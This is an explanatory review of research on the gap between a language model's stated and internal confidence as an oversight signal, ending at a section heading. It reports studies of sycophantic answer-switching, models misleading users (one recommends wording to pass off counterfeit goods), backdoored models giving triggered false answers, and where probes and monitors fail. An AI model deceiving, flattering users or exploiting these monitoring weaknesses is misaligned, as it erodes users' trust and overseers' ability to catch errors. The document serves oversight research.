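# Confidence training and the gap between a language model's stated and internal confidence as an oversight signal

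## Stated confidence, internal confidence and the gap between them

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. At each step, it computes a probability for every token that could come next and adds one of those tokens to the text. If a user asks the model a question and then asks how sure it is, it will usually give a figure, such as 95%. This figure is its stated confidence. The model generates it as text, like the answer itself, and it may not match other evidence of the model's certainty. Internal confidence is an estimate based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens, the answers the model gives when asked again, or the activity inside the network. The confidence gap is stated confidence minus internal confidence for the same answer.

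The gap matters to people who oversee AI systems because a large one may be a sign that a confident answer is poorly supported. Confidence training, which developers use to improve the confidence a model states, may shrink the gap by making stated confidence more accurate, or it may remove the warning sign without fixing the problem. Telling these outcomes apart requires knowing exactly what the stated and internal figures measure.

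### How a model states its confidence

The simplest way to measure a model's stated confidence is to ask for a number. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, had models write an answer after the label "Guess:" and a figure between 0 and 1 after the label "Probability:". A model can also state confidence in words, such as "probably" or "I'm not completely sure", which researchers usually have a second language model convert into a number. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rate how decisive each claim in a response sounds, from 0 to 1. Its ratings correlated at about 0.67 with those of human readers.

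Models may express confidence better in words than in numbers. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested 80 models on a hard multiple-choice exam and found that hedging words, scored by a second model, separated right answers from wrong ones better than self-reported numbers did. At least among small models, some of that advantage arose because they often ignored the instructions. The scoring model marked the botched responses as uncertain, and many of them were wrong anyway. Numbers also bunch together. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) reports stated figures so crowded at the top of the scale that no cut-off would reject a high proportion of the false claims.

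A language model seems to compute its stated confidence separately from its token probabilities. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examines the last token before the answer, whose internal state directly yields the probabilities for the answer's first token. If the stated confidence came from those probabilities, interventions at that position should change it, but they did not. A richer representation of confidence forms just after the answer, and it does affect the stated confidence. On this account, the model answers first and then assesses how well the answer fits the question, so its stated confidence can differ from the token probability without any dishonesty.

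### Four estimates of internal confidence

Answer-token probability is the most direct. Take the probability the model gave to each of the answer's n tokens, multiply them, and take the nth root:

answer-token probability = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Taking the root of an answer's probability keeps long answers from scoring low merely for being long. The result measures how predictable the exact wording was, which is not quite how likely the answer is to be true. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, pointed out that paraphrases make a free-form answer ambiguous. For example, a model splits probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", though a marker would accept either.

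An overseer needs log probabilities (the logarithms of the token probabilities) to compute this gap, and outsiders can no longer count on getting them. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes a programming interface that returns the log probability of each output token, along with a few of the most likely alternatives. A later thread on the company's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message indicating that the feature is unavailable for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. On Google's forum, a user reports in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that those models don't return log probabilities, although Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

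P(True) comes from Kadavath and colleagues. After the model has answered, a new prompt repeats the question, shows the answer as a "Proposed Answer", and asks whether it is (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to (A). It is the measure most similar to stated confidence, since both evaluate a finished answer, but the overseer reads it from the probabilities instead of the text. It requires a second query and, again, log probabilities. It also needs worked examples in the prompt. Without them, the models' P(True) was near 50% for typical answers and was a poor guide to accuracy. It improved when the prompt contained 20 examples, and improved further when the prompt also showed several of the model's own sampled answers beside the one being evaluated.

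Measuring agreement across repeated samples requires only the model's text, so it works on any model a user can query. Liu and colleagues drew 20 further responses to the same question and had a judge model compare each with the original claim, scoring 0 if the response supported the claim, 0.5 if it had no bearing on it and 1 if it contradicted it. They defined internal confidence as 1 minus the average score. This method requires 20 extra responses and 20 judgements for every claim.

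This estimate measures how stable a model's answers are. It can help reveal confabulation, where a model gives a fluent, assured answer despite having little knowledge, because confabulated answers vary. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* gives a medical example. When asked about the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, under identical instructions. But if a model has learned a misconception from bad training data, it repeats the misconception every time, and agreement comes out near 1.

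A probe is a small classifier that reads a property, such as likely correctness, from a model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers that its layers pass along. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) averaged the last layer's hidden states over the answer's tokens and fitted a logistic regression to predict whether the answer was right. Of the four methods, probing requires the most access. The overseer needs the model's internals, which for a closed model means working at the developer or with its permission. Fitting the classifier also takes a set of questions with known answers. A probe measures whether the model's hidden states resemble those that accompanied right answers in that set.

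### One question, three gaps

Suppose a user asks who designed a bridge in a small town. The model answers with a six-token name and states a confidence of 0.95. The answer-token probability is 0.90. The model gives the same name in 11 of 20 further samples, so agreement is 0.55. A probe gives 0.40.

| Measure of internal confidence | Reading | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probability | 0.90 | 0.05 |
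| Agreement across 20 samples | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.40 | 0.55 |

An overseer who had only the token probabilities would accept this answer, while one who had either of the other readings would probably stop it. This disagreement doesn't come from a measurement error, and the first two readings are in fact consistent. An average of 0.90 per token over six tokens gives the whole name a probability of 0.90⁶, or about 0.53, so the model should repeat the name in roughly half the samples, and it does. Taking the nth root hides this lower probability for the whole name. Twenty samples is also a small number. The standard error on 11 out of 20 is about 0.11, so a second batch could easily put the gap at 0.30 or 0.50. The probe may have detected something about this particular answer, or it may have learned that the model tends to get questions about obscure bridges wrong.

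### Calibration, faithfulness and resolution

The gap compares a model's stated confidence with its internal confidence, and either can differ from the model's actual accuracy. A stated confidence of 0.95 is too high if the model is right less than 95% of the time when it states 0.95.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and that frequency: of the answers given 70%, 70% are correct. The usual summary is expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort the answers into bins by confidence, commonly ten, and take the distance between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the bin's share of the answers:

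ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total. Zero is perfect.

A model that gets 70% of its answers right and states a confidence of 0.70 every time has zero calibration error, but its confidence gives no clue to which answers are wrong. It lacks resolution, the ability of a confidence measure to separate likely right answers from likely wrong ones. The standard measure of resolution is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The model that always states 0.70 scores 0.5, the same as guessing, while a perfect ranking scores 1. Tao and colleagues found that in practice, too, good calibration does not guarantee good error ranking.

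The Brier score reflects both. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A stated confidence of 0.95 scores 0.0025 if the answer is right and 0.9025 if it is wrong, while 0.5 scores 0.25 either way. A model gets the lowest average score by reporting the true probability that its answer is right, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule and a natural candidate for a training reward.

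Faithfulness leaves correctness out. It is agreement between stated and internal confidence, whether or not the answer is right. Liu and colleagues score a response of N claims as

faithfulness = 1 − (1/N) × Σ |decisiveness − internal confidence|

with decisiveness read from the wording and internal confidence from sample agreement. For a single answer with a stated number, the same arithmetic gives 1 minus the size of the gap, so the bridge answer scores 0.95, 0.60 or 0.45 depending on the measure. A model that repeats a popular myth in all 20 samples and states 0.99 is almost perfectly faithful. It is also wrong.

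Tran scored stated confidence and three of the internal measures, leaving out agreement across samples, on one set of answers, 195 trivia questions put to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba:

| Measure | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.497 | 0.564 |
| Answer-token probability | 0.230 | 0.852 |
| P(True) | 0.220 | 0.852 |
| Probe, on questions it had not seen | 0.118 | 0.848 |

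The three internal measures rank answers about equally well, while stated confidence hardly ranks them at all. Stated confidence was also too low, which is the less familiar error. The model stated 0.28 on average but was right 59% of the time, so a gap can be negative. When the user then pushed a wrong answer, the order of the measures changed. AUROC for stated confidence rose to 0.729, while answer-token probability fell to 0.630 and the probe to 0.649. P(True) stayed at 0.862. Other models showed different patterns, but their measures disagreed too, and Tran concludes that the measures cannot all be estimates of one underlying belief.

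Probe results warrant extra suspicion because a probe can perform worse on new questions. Tran's probe had an AUROC of 1.000 on the questions used to fit it and 0.848 on new ones. The drop can be larger when the subject changes. Kadavath and colleagues trained a related readout, P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", to predict from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly. After training on trivia, it reached an AUROC of 0.864 on trivia and 0.606 on a story-completion test.

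### How measurement choices alter the comparison

Kim and Kang asked how much of the difference between stated confidence and answer-token probability comes from how researchers measure them. They tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question-answering datasets, for a total of 20 settings. In each setting, they kept the model's answer, its stated confidence and the judgment of whether the answer was correct fixed, and measured the answer's token probability after different prompts. One prompt contained only the question, and another was the original prompt, which had asked for a guess and a probability.

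For identical answers, the average token score ranged from 0.149 in one context to 0.732 in another. At those averages, the same answer with a stated confidence of 0.95 would show a confidence gap of 0.80 in the first context and 0.22 in the second.

Kim and Kang compare the ECE and AUROC of stated confidence with those of the token score over whole datasets. With the token score read after the bare question, the two measures differed by 0.304 in ECE on average, and changing the context shifted that difference by 0.287. Under AUROC, the shift (0.189) was larger than the difference (0.145). Under each metric, the change reversed which measure scored better in 8 of the 20 settings. Most of this effect came from the wording of the instruction, and little from the position of the answer. The marking rule also mattered, since replacing lenient marking with exact string matching moved the ECE comparison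 by 0.181 after the bare question, though by only 0.005 after the original prompt.

Stated confidence also depends on how an answer is worded. When Kim and Kang gave the model answers to rate, its confidence was 0.114 higher for a correct answer in its standard form than for an equally correct alias, but only 0.056 higher for a correct answer than for another model's plausible wrong one. On questions the model had got wrong, it rated its own wrong answer about as highly as the correct one.

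An overseer should read the token score under the prompt that produced the answer, set any alarm threshold using that same prompt, and report the prompt in full. The experiments cover short English answers. Four models of up to 72 billion parameters showed the same shift, but closed models and answers that follow reasoning remain untested. The problem also extends beyond token scores. Xia and Ulmer (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, found that common methods with good calibration or good resolution can still give unstable readings when the prompt changes, or fail to react when the answer's meaning changes.

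### The confidence behind "probably"

Hedging words are also hard to interpret, because a model might use "perhaps" in its own way but consistently. An overseer could then learn how much confidence each phrase expresses for that model. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. For each phrase, such as "I think" or "probably", it averaged the internal confidence of the sentences in which a model used the phrase, measured by agreement across 20 samples. Because it uses agreement, this method bears on faithfulness. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) instead assigns a phrase the accuracy of the answers that contain it, which bears on calibration.

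The internal confidence behind a hedging word changes with the subject. In the open model Qwen3-32B, "probably" corresponded to an internal confidence of 0.66 on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure people and works, and 0.96 on school science. "Possibly" corresponded to 0.50 and 0.86. The model's internal confidence was therefore higher when it said "possibly" about school science than when it said "probably" on PopQA. Human readers put "probably" at about 0.70. Part of the explanation may be that the prompt told the models to hedge, and school science questions gave them little to be uncertain about.

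Qwen3-32B's rankings of the phrases correlated at 0.88 across pairs of datasets when Liu and Cohan counted the absence of any hedge as a phrase, but at only 0.27 when they left it out. So for this model, the presence or absence of a hedge is mostly what carries over from one subject to another, and the choice of hedge adds little. Single sentences can also understate or overstate a model's internal confidence. Qwen3-32B wrote that it was "uncertain" of a man's birthplace when its samples agreed completely, and GPT-5 softened a claim about algae in cold oceans only with "often" when its internal confidence in the claim was 0.25.

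### Why an overseer would want the gap

Calibration, resolution and the Brier score all require known correct answers, which an overseer of a working system usually lacks because people tend to ask models things they don't already know. The gap between stated and internal confidence can be measured without knowing the correct answer to the question being checked, because it compares two readings from the same model. A program can therefore compute it for thousands of answers and pass those with the widest gaps to a person or a more intensive check. The gap might also reveal failures that someone reading only the text would miss. A model might state high confidence in a confabulated answer but give different answers when sampled repeatedly. Under sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user against its own better estimate, P(True) might stay low. Under concealment, where a model asserts something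 that its other signals indicate is false, a probe might show the discrepancy. How reliably gaps identify any of these failures has to be tested, and a harmless change of prompt can also produce a wide gap.

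## What a confidence gap can reveal about errors, sycophancy and concealment

A wide confidence gap could indicate confabulation, sycophancy or concealment, and each should produce a different pattern of signals. Confabulated answers should vary across repeated samples, while a sycophantic or concealing model may give the same answer every time, even though P(True) or a probe's score is higher for a different answer.

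| Suspected cause | Agreement across samples | P(True) or probe, for the answer given | Rival answer favoured internally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | Low | Low or middling | None stands out |
| Sycophancy | May be high once the user has spoken | Low | The model's own earlier answer |
| Concealment | May be high | Low | The answer the model withholds |

The size of a confidence gap can't show whether error, sycophancy or concealment caused it. Suppose a model names a bridge's designer with a stated confidence of 0.95, but its P(True), the probability it assigns internally to that answer being correct, is 0.10. The model may have guessed among dozens of possible designers, or it may be hiding the right one. To distinguish these cases, an overseer has to find out which other answer, if any, the internal signals favour.

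*The Character of Confabulation* combines the gap between self-reported and actual confidence with two other measurements, the entropy of the token probabilities and how elaborate the answer is. All three are based on markers from a clinical study of patients with memory disorders. The resulting categories agreed well with 50 hand-labelled examples (a kappa of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But the experiment used 200 responses from one model of 1.5 billion parameters. The agreement figure also applies to the whole scheme, so it gives little idea of how well the gap would do alone.

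### When answers and probes disagree

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examines how often, and in what ways, a model's answers and hidden states contradict each other. It tests only GPT2-XL and GPT-J, which are primitive by current standards, but its classification of the disagreements is still useful.

The study compared two measures of each model's confidence on questions with two possible answers. The first was a query, which compared the probabilities the model gave to the two answers. The second was a linear probe of the final hidden state, trained on question-and-answer pairs labelled correct or incorrect. Neither method involves asking the model how sure it is, so both measures are internal. In the study's illustration, the question is whether Sting is a police officer. The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.70, while the probe puts the chance that "yes"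 is incorrect at 0.9.

They defined three kinds of disagreement:

- Confabulation: the query confidently gives a wrong answer and the probe is uncertain.
- "Deception": the query is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right.
- Heterogeneity: the query and the probe each do better on a different set of questions.

The paper itself puts "deception" in quotation marks. It takes the word from earlier work and does not claim that the models intended anything. It treats a confident contradiction as necessary, but not sufficient, for a model to believe one thing and say another.

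Confident contradictions were rare on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions drawn from web searches, and SciQ, a set of science exam questions. On both, querying the model gave the right answer and the probe the wrong one nearly as often as the reverse. Only CREAK, a collection of true and false factual claims, produced a significant number of "deception" cases, and it also produced many cases where the probe was wrong instead.

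The CREAK results are a weak basis for suspecting concealment. Queries were right 51.1% of the time for GPT2-XL and 50.4% for GPT-J, which is about chance, while probes reached 63.5% and 71.0%. Liu, Casper and colleagues used only one prompt per dataset and thought that better prompts, particularly for CREAK, would substantially change the mix of disagreements. A prompt that fails to draw out what a model has learned can therefore produce the same results as a model withholding it.

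Unlike the query, the probe also had the advantage of being trained on labelled examples. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question-and-answer pairs, querying the fine-tuned model was more accurate than probing the original by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but less accurate by 1.7 on BoolQ. So some of what looks like hidden knowledge may come from the probe's own training. The two methods also made different mistakes. On SciQ, querying GPT-J gave 84.1% accuracy and probing gave 88.6%, but a weighted average of the two gave 90.5%. An overseer who always trusted the probe over the answer would therefore have discarded some correct information.

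### Why stated confidence can drift harmlessly

Stated confidence adds further sources of disagreement. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied how three families of small open models represent accuracy and stated confidence internally. They trained one linear probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence the model states when asked only to rate its chances. Each probe defines a direction in the model's hidden-state space. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

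In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the similarity between the two directions stayed below 0.04 at every layer, which is typical of random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. Yet the accuracy probe's readings correlated at 0.80 with how often the model was right. The model contained the information needed to state its confidence more accurately, but apparently didn't use it. Miao and Ungar also showed that the confidence direction affects what the model states. Pushing Mistral-7B's hidden states along it raised average stated confidence on a set of maths problems from 65% to 99%, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 23%.

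When Qwen2.5 only rated its chances of solving a problem, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy were weakly aligned, with a similarity of up to 0.26, but when it solved the problem and rated itself in one response, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. Since many evaluations ask for an answer and a confidence rating together, some of the gap they measure may come from the request format.

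The near-perpendicular result has two limitations. The two main probes read hidden states produced under different prompts, which could itself reduce the similarity between their directions. Perpendicular directions can also give related readings, because the features that make up a hidden state are correlated with one another. Still, the result suggests a plausible way that a wide gap could arise without the model suppressing anything.

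A different explanation, from Kumaran's *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), is that stated confidence largely expresses a model's readiness to commit to its answer. In the first stage of the experiment, a model answered a question and rated its confidence, with no mention of a second stage. In the second, it saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a fictitious user or say "I don't know". Kumaran then compared how well the confidence rating predicted this choice with how well it predicted whether the answer was right.

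Across 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and rating format, the AUROC of stated confidence was on average 0.16 higher for the choice than for correctness. Calibrated token probabilities showed no reliable difference. The result for stated confidence was about as strong in the four reasoning models among the eight tested.

An obvious objection is that even an honest but noisy estimate of correctness would predict a model's choice better than it predicts the truth if the model commits whenever its confidence passes some threshold, because the choice is then computed from the estimate. Kumaran tried to rule this out in the four non-reasoning models by removing the part of stated confidence that token probability could account for. What remained still predicted the choice in all eight combinations of model and dataset, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median AUROC for correctness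 was 0.49, about chance.

I don't think that result quite settles the question, because if the rating and the choice both draw on one faulty internal estimate, their shared error would look much the same as a separate readiness to commit. Evidence from inside the models gives Kumaran's account some further support. A probe on Gemma 4's hidden state, read just after the answer and before the second prompt, predicted the later choice with an AUROC of 0.94, while the corresponding probe for correctness reached only about 0.66. Under either account, part of the stated confidence carries no information about whether the answer is right.

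If a model states 0.95 and the answer-token probability is 0.50, the model may simply tend to stand by its answers. The gap could still mislead a user, but it would be poor evidence of concealment. The gap is even harder to interpret for reasoning models. Their uncertainty is spread over a long chain of text, and in four of the seven cases where Kumaran had both measures, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probability did.

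### When a user pushes a wrong answer

Sycophancy should be easier to study because an experimenter can record every signal before and after the user objects. Few studies do this for both stated and internal confidence. The most direct evidence comes from Tran's trivia experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, which included a challenge in which the user called the answer wrong and named a plausible but incorrect alternative.

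Before generating any data, Tran registered the prediction that stated confidence would rise under such pressure while the probe's estimate of correctness would not, which is the pattern an overseer would hope for. Instead, stated confidence fell by 0.17 on average. A second prediction, that the probe would forecast correctness after the challenge better than stated confidence did, was not supported either, because the probe's advantage was only 0.06 and the confidence interval included zero. All results below from this experiment are exploratory.

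Among 200 questions, the challenge turned 30 correct answers into wrong ones, and P(True) fell by an average of 0.845 on those 30. This is the pattern expected of sycophancy, in which the model adopts the user's answer but rates it as probably false when asked separately. The confidence gap would have missed much of this because both measures were low after the challenge. P(True) can average at most 0.155 after a drop of 0.845, and stated confidence averaged only 0.10 across the questions. The low P(True) was the useful signal here, rather than the gap.

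The other two internal measures were less helpful. Answer-token probability rose by 0.02 overall. The probe's reading barely changed on average, but it fell on answers that switched from right to wrong and rose by 0.27 on answers that had been wrong all along. On questions Tran had kept out of the probe's training, the reading on persistently wrong answers rose by 0.32 even when the user applied no pressure and only asked the model to answer again. Llama-3-8B showed a smaller rise of 0.20, and the effect did not replicate on four other models. At least for Qwen2.5-7B, repetition alone can raise the probe's reading on a wrong answer and so narrow the gap.

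Other studies suggest that token probability often follows the answer a model has just adopted. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), models that abandoned a correct answer under peer pressure gave their new, wrong answer a mean probability of 0.92. Before the pressure, they had given the correct answer 0.90 and the answer their peers pushed 0.06. If such a model stated a confidence of 0.95 after switching, the gap between its stated confidence and its token probability would be 0.03. *Check My Work?* (2025) found a similar shift in GPT-4.1-nano, which generally gave answer options a higher probability when a student mentioned them, regardless of how plausible they had been initially.

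A model may retain traces of its original answer internally after giving a different one. *Silent Dissent* (2026) reports that agents that yield to a majority still represent the premise they started with. The earlier studies it reviews had more mixed results. Some found that the correct answer was overridden or erased in a model's late layers, while others found components that still signalled that the claim the model had endorsed was wrong. A probe on the late layers can't recover an answer that has been erased there, which may be one reason to compare readings from several depths.

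Yielding to a user may not be sycophancy, since a model that doesn't know the answer may have good reason to take the user's suggestion. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) treats yielding under certainty as the baseline for pure sycophancy and measures how much more often models switch when they are uncertain. The increase averaged between 10.6 and 27.5 percentage points depending on the dataset, and reached 70.2 points for Llama 3.3 70B on economics questions. In those extra cases, low internal confidence before the challenge would suggest that the model didn't know the answer.

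However, some models give in to social pressure even when their internal confidence is high. In *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen2.5 went along with strong group pressure more than 60% of the time even when its internal confidence margin was close to the maximum of 1. In such cases, an overseer would want to measure confidence before the user gave an opinion. High initial confidence in one answer, followed by a switch with no new argument, is better evidence of sycophancy than the model's stated or internal confidence after the switch.

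Some of the yielding may not be social. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, repeating a wrong answer in the prompt without attributing it to anyone moved the models far more than one named speaker did (91.6% against 51.3%). Similarly, Tran found that 77 correct answers changed when the user stated a wrong answer without any accusation, compared with 30 under the full challenge. The models may be copying text as much as deferring to people, and a confidence gap can't distinguish the two.

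*BASIL* (2025) provides a way to separate deference to the user from a reasonable response to evidence. It asks for a model's stated probability twice, once when a third party holds the belief and once when the user does, and compares the log odds:

shift towards the user = log(p_user / (1 − p_user)) − log(p_third / (1 − p_third))

Suppose a model states 0.60 confidence in a claim when nobody has given an opinion, 0.70 when a third party endorses it and 0.85 when the user does. The step from 0.60 to 0.70 could be a sensible reaction to testimony. The extra step to 0.85, a shift of about 0.89 in natural log odds, depends only on who is speaking. An overseer could apply the same control to P(True) or a probe instead of stated probabilities. Without such a control, an overseer who compares the model's confidence before and after the user gives an opinion would count ordinary learning from the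 user as sycophancy.

### When a model misleads

Identifying concealment requires some signal besides a wrong answer that marks the model's assertion as false. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) looked for such a signal by asking models to give two ratings with every answer. The first, belief, is how likely the answer is to be factually correct. The second, commitment, is how firmly the model could defend the answer if challenged, whether or not it is true. Models choose both ratings from lists of ten phrases, which the researchers convert to numbers from 0.05 to 0.95.

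The model writes both the commitment and belief ratings as text, so both are forms of stated confidence, and a low belief rating doesn't show what the model internally represents as true. The researchers' main gap, commitment minus belief, is therefore a difference between two statements. They also took two internal measurements, P(True) and the average probability of the tokens in the whole response.

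The main tests used three open models: Qwen3-32B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-20B. The test items were 100 ethical dilemmas with two options each from ThoughtCrime, 300 scenarios from DeceptionBench in which a role or an incentive encourages dishonesty, and 334 items on known facts and disinformation from MASK. The researchers gave each item under five instructions. Two did not call for a falsehood, and three told the model to answer incorrectly, with varying degrees of plausibility and certainty. A separate model, GPT-5-Nano, then read the reasoning and the answer, but not the ratings, and flagged attempts to mislead someone.

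When told to lie, the models reported very low belief in their flagged answers, averaging between 0.05 and 0.115, as expected given that they had been told to be incorrect. Adding a demand for maximum certainty to the prompt raised Qwen's commitment to its flagged answers on ThoughtCrime, meaning how firmly it would defend them, from 0.44 to 0.85, while its belief went from 0.07 to 0.05. An overseer who asked only about commitment could therefore get a figure that a prompt had nearly doubled.

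The responses that misled without being instructed to are closer to the behavior an overseer worries about. Under the neutral prompt, GPT-5-Nano flagged 47% of Qwen's responses and 57% of GLM's on DeceptionBench, and 27% and 22% respectively on MASK. In one flagged response, Qwen played a salesperson selling counterfeit fashion. It recommended descriptions that would suggest the goods were authentic without claiming so, then gave its answer a commitment of 0.75 and a belief of 0.05.

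The table shows how well each signal separated flagged from unflagged responses when no falsehood had been requested. The figures are AUROCs, so 0.5 is chance level.

| Signal | Qwen, DeceptionBench | Qwen, MASK | GLM, DeceptionBench | GLM, MASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low belief | 0.884 | 0.864 | 0.716 | 0.825 |
| Commitment minus belief | 0.756 | 0.823 | 0.705 | 0.819 |
| Low commitment | 0.732 | 0.723 | 0.558 | 0.649 |
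| Low P(True) | 0.710 | 0.856 | 0.643 | 0.642 |
| Commitment minus P(True) | 0.616 | 0.809 | 0.526 | 0.500 |
| Low average token probability | 0.603 | 0.608 | 0.522 | 0.737 |

Low belief did best in every column, and better than the gap between the two ratings. On DeceptionBench, Qwen's average belief was 0.46 lower in flagged responses than in unflagged ones (0.35 against 0.81), and its average commitment was also lower, by 0.18. The gap did worse because subtracting one rating from the other cancels part of the difference that the overseer is trying to detect.

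Commitment minus P(True) is the closest measure in these results to the usual confidence gap. The subtraction lost information, as in Tran's experiment, since the difference did worse than P(True) alone in all four columns. For GLM it was at or near chance. GLM's P(True) was also a poor measure, since it stayed high on many answers that GLM rated as false when asked in words.

Token probability was no better as an internal reference. Asad and colleagues put commitment and average token probability on a common scale and compared them in flagged responses. Commitment was relatively low for Qwen on DeceptionBench (−0.54) and relatively high for GPT-OSS (up to +0.80), and the direction was not consistent across models. A detector that looks for stated confidence above token confidence would therefore tend to select the wrong responses for some models.

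GPT-OSS was an exception in other respects. On DeceptionBench, low token probability scored 0.754 for GPT-OSS and low belief only 0.600, but the model produced just 33 flagged responses with a token reading and 27 with a belief rating. Like Qwen and GLM, DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, had higher commitment than belief when a response was flagged and lower commitment than belief when it was not.

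The paper's highest detection score for belief, 0.99, comes from pooling results across all the instructions, including those that told the model to lie, so it partly measures which prompt the model received. The within-condition scores in the table are a fairer guide to how well detection would work in practice.

Even these scores measure the detection of deception only as well as the labels identify it. GPT-5-Nano agreed well with human annotators, with an F1 score of 0.916 on deceptive responses, but matched another judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, on only 69.5% of a 600-response sample. The belief question is also a problem because some responses, such as a plan for describing counterfeit handbags, aren't true or false. A rating of "almost certainly incorrect" may then express disapproval of the plan. A low rating could still be a useful alarm, but it would detect something broader than false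 statements.

The ratings reflect more than the surrounding instructions. When Qwen and GLM each saw only the question and their own finished answer in a fresh context, they still gave flagged answers to neutral prompts a lower average belief rating (0.16 to 0.56) than unflagged ones (0.77 to 0.81).

Asad and colleagues trained probes on the hidden states of Qwen and GPT-OSS as the models judged finished responses. These probes identified deceptive responses with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.96, but they did no better than randomly chosen directions when applied to hidden states from when the responses were being written. The models can recognise deception in finished responses, but this test gives no evidence that they represent it while writing. A monitor using such a probe would have to run it on a second pass over the answer.

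### How training changes the signal

Asad and colleagues also tested whether the belief rating stays the same after training. They fine-tuned Qwen on nearly 22,000 ThoughtCrime scenarios with the unethical option as the target answer. The examples contained no confidence ratings or instructions to deceive. Under the neutral prompt, commitment rose by 0.098 on DeceptionBench and 0.106 on MASK, neither of which was used in training, while belief changed by 0.002 or less. On items where the model misled both before and after fine-tuning, the share of answers with high commitment rose from 5% to 40% on DeceptionBench and from 8% to 37% on MASK.

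The fine-tuned model had become more assertive in its deceptive answers, while the rating that could expose them had hardly changed. That combination would be dangerous for users, since human annotators shown two deceptive responses to the same prompt preferred the one with the higher commitment in 37 of 47 decided comparisons. It would be manageable for an overseer, who could still check the rating.

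A different kind of training did change it. The researchers used published models with a backdoor, meaning they had been trained to behave differently when a particular trigger appears. These models answered yes-or-no questions correctly unless the user's message contained a female name, an informal greeting or a morning timestamp, in which case they gave the opposite answer. Six of the twelve combinations of model and trigger worked reliably enough to study, and they produced 877 false answers.

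Average belief in those false answers ranged from 0.45 to 0.87, far above models' ratings of lies they had been told to tell. In the most extreme case, Qwen2.5-72B with the name trigger gave its false answers a belief of 0.866 and its correct ones 0.889, and belief, commitment and token probability all separated the two no better than chance. In the other five combinations, lower belief still helped distinguish false answers from correct ones, with AUROCs from 0.62 to 0.85. Token probability often did better, reaching 0.98 for one version of Gemma.

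The backdoored models may not have been concealing anything, since their reasoning usually treated the false answer as correct and GPT-5-Nano flagged only 11% to 25% of the false answers as deceptive. They may have learned that the answer changes when the trigger is present. Either way, an overseer can't always rely on a low truth rating to expose a false answer. Fine-tuning on unethical choices changed what the model would defend but left its truth rating low, whereas direct training on false answers could also raise the model's truth rating for those answers. No one in these experiments trained a model to manipulate the ratings themselves, which would be a harder test.

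### Why most alarms could be false

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when concealment is rare. Suppose a detector screens 10,000 answers, of which 100 (1%) conceal something. If it catches 80% of those, it raises 80 true alarms. If it also flags 5% of the other 9,900, it raises 495 false alarms. Only about one alarm in seven is real, and the detector misses 20 answers that conceal something.

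Those rates are optimistic compared with the results above. If the scores of honest and deceptive answers form two bell curves of equal width, a detector that catches 80% of deceptive answers at a 5% false-alarm rate has an AUROC of about 0.96. A detector with the best AUROC in the table, 0.884, would catch roughly 52 of the 100 concealed answers at the same false-alarm rate, still with 495 false alarms. Qwen reached that figure on a benchmark where nearly half its responses were deceptive, so most alarms there would have been correct.

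The first detector would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.8%, while still catching 80 concealed answers, for half its alarms to be real. A second check with the same error rates could help. If its errors were independent of the first detector's, it would confirm 64 of the 80 true alarms and about 25 of the 495 false ones. But two confidence signals from the same model are unlikely to fail independently, because an obscure question could lower both P(True) and agreement across samples even when the model isn't concealing anything.

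## How models are trained to state better confidence

An overseer would need fewer alarms if models stated their confidence accurately, and developers can train for this in several ways. The methods differ most in their target, the quantity that training pushes stated confidence toward. Training toward whether the answer was right may shrink the gap between stated and internal confidence as a side effect, while training toward an internal measure, such as a probe's reading, shrinks it directly, even where that measure is wrong.

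### Rewarding right answers and accurate confidence

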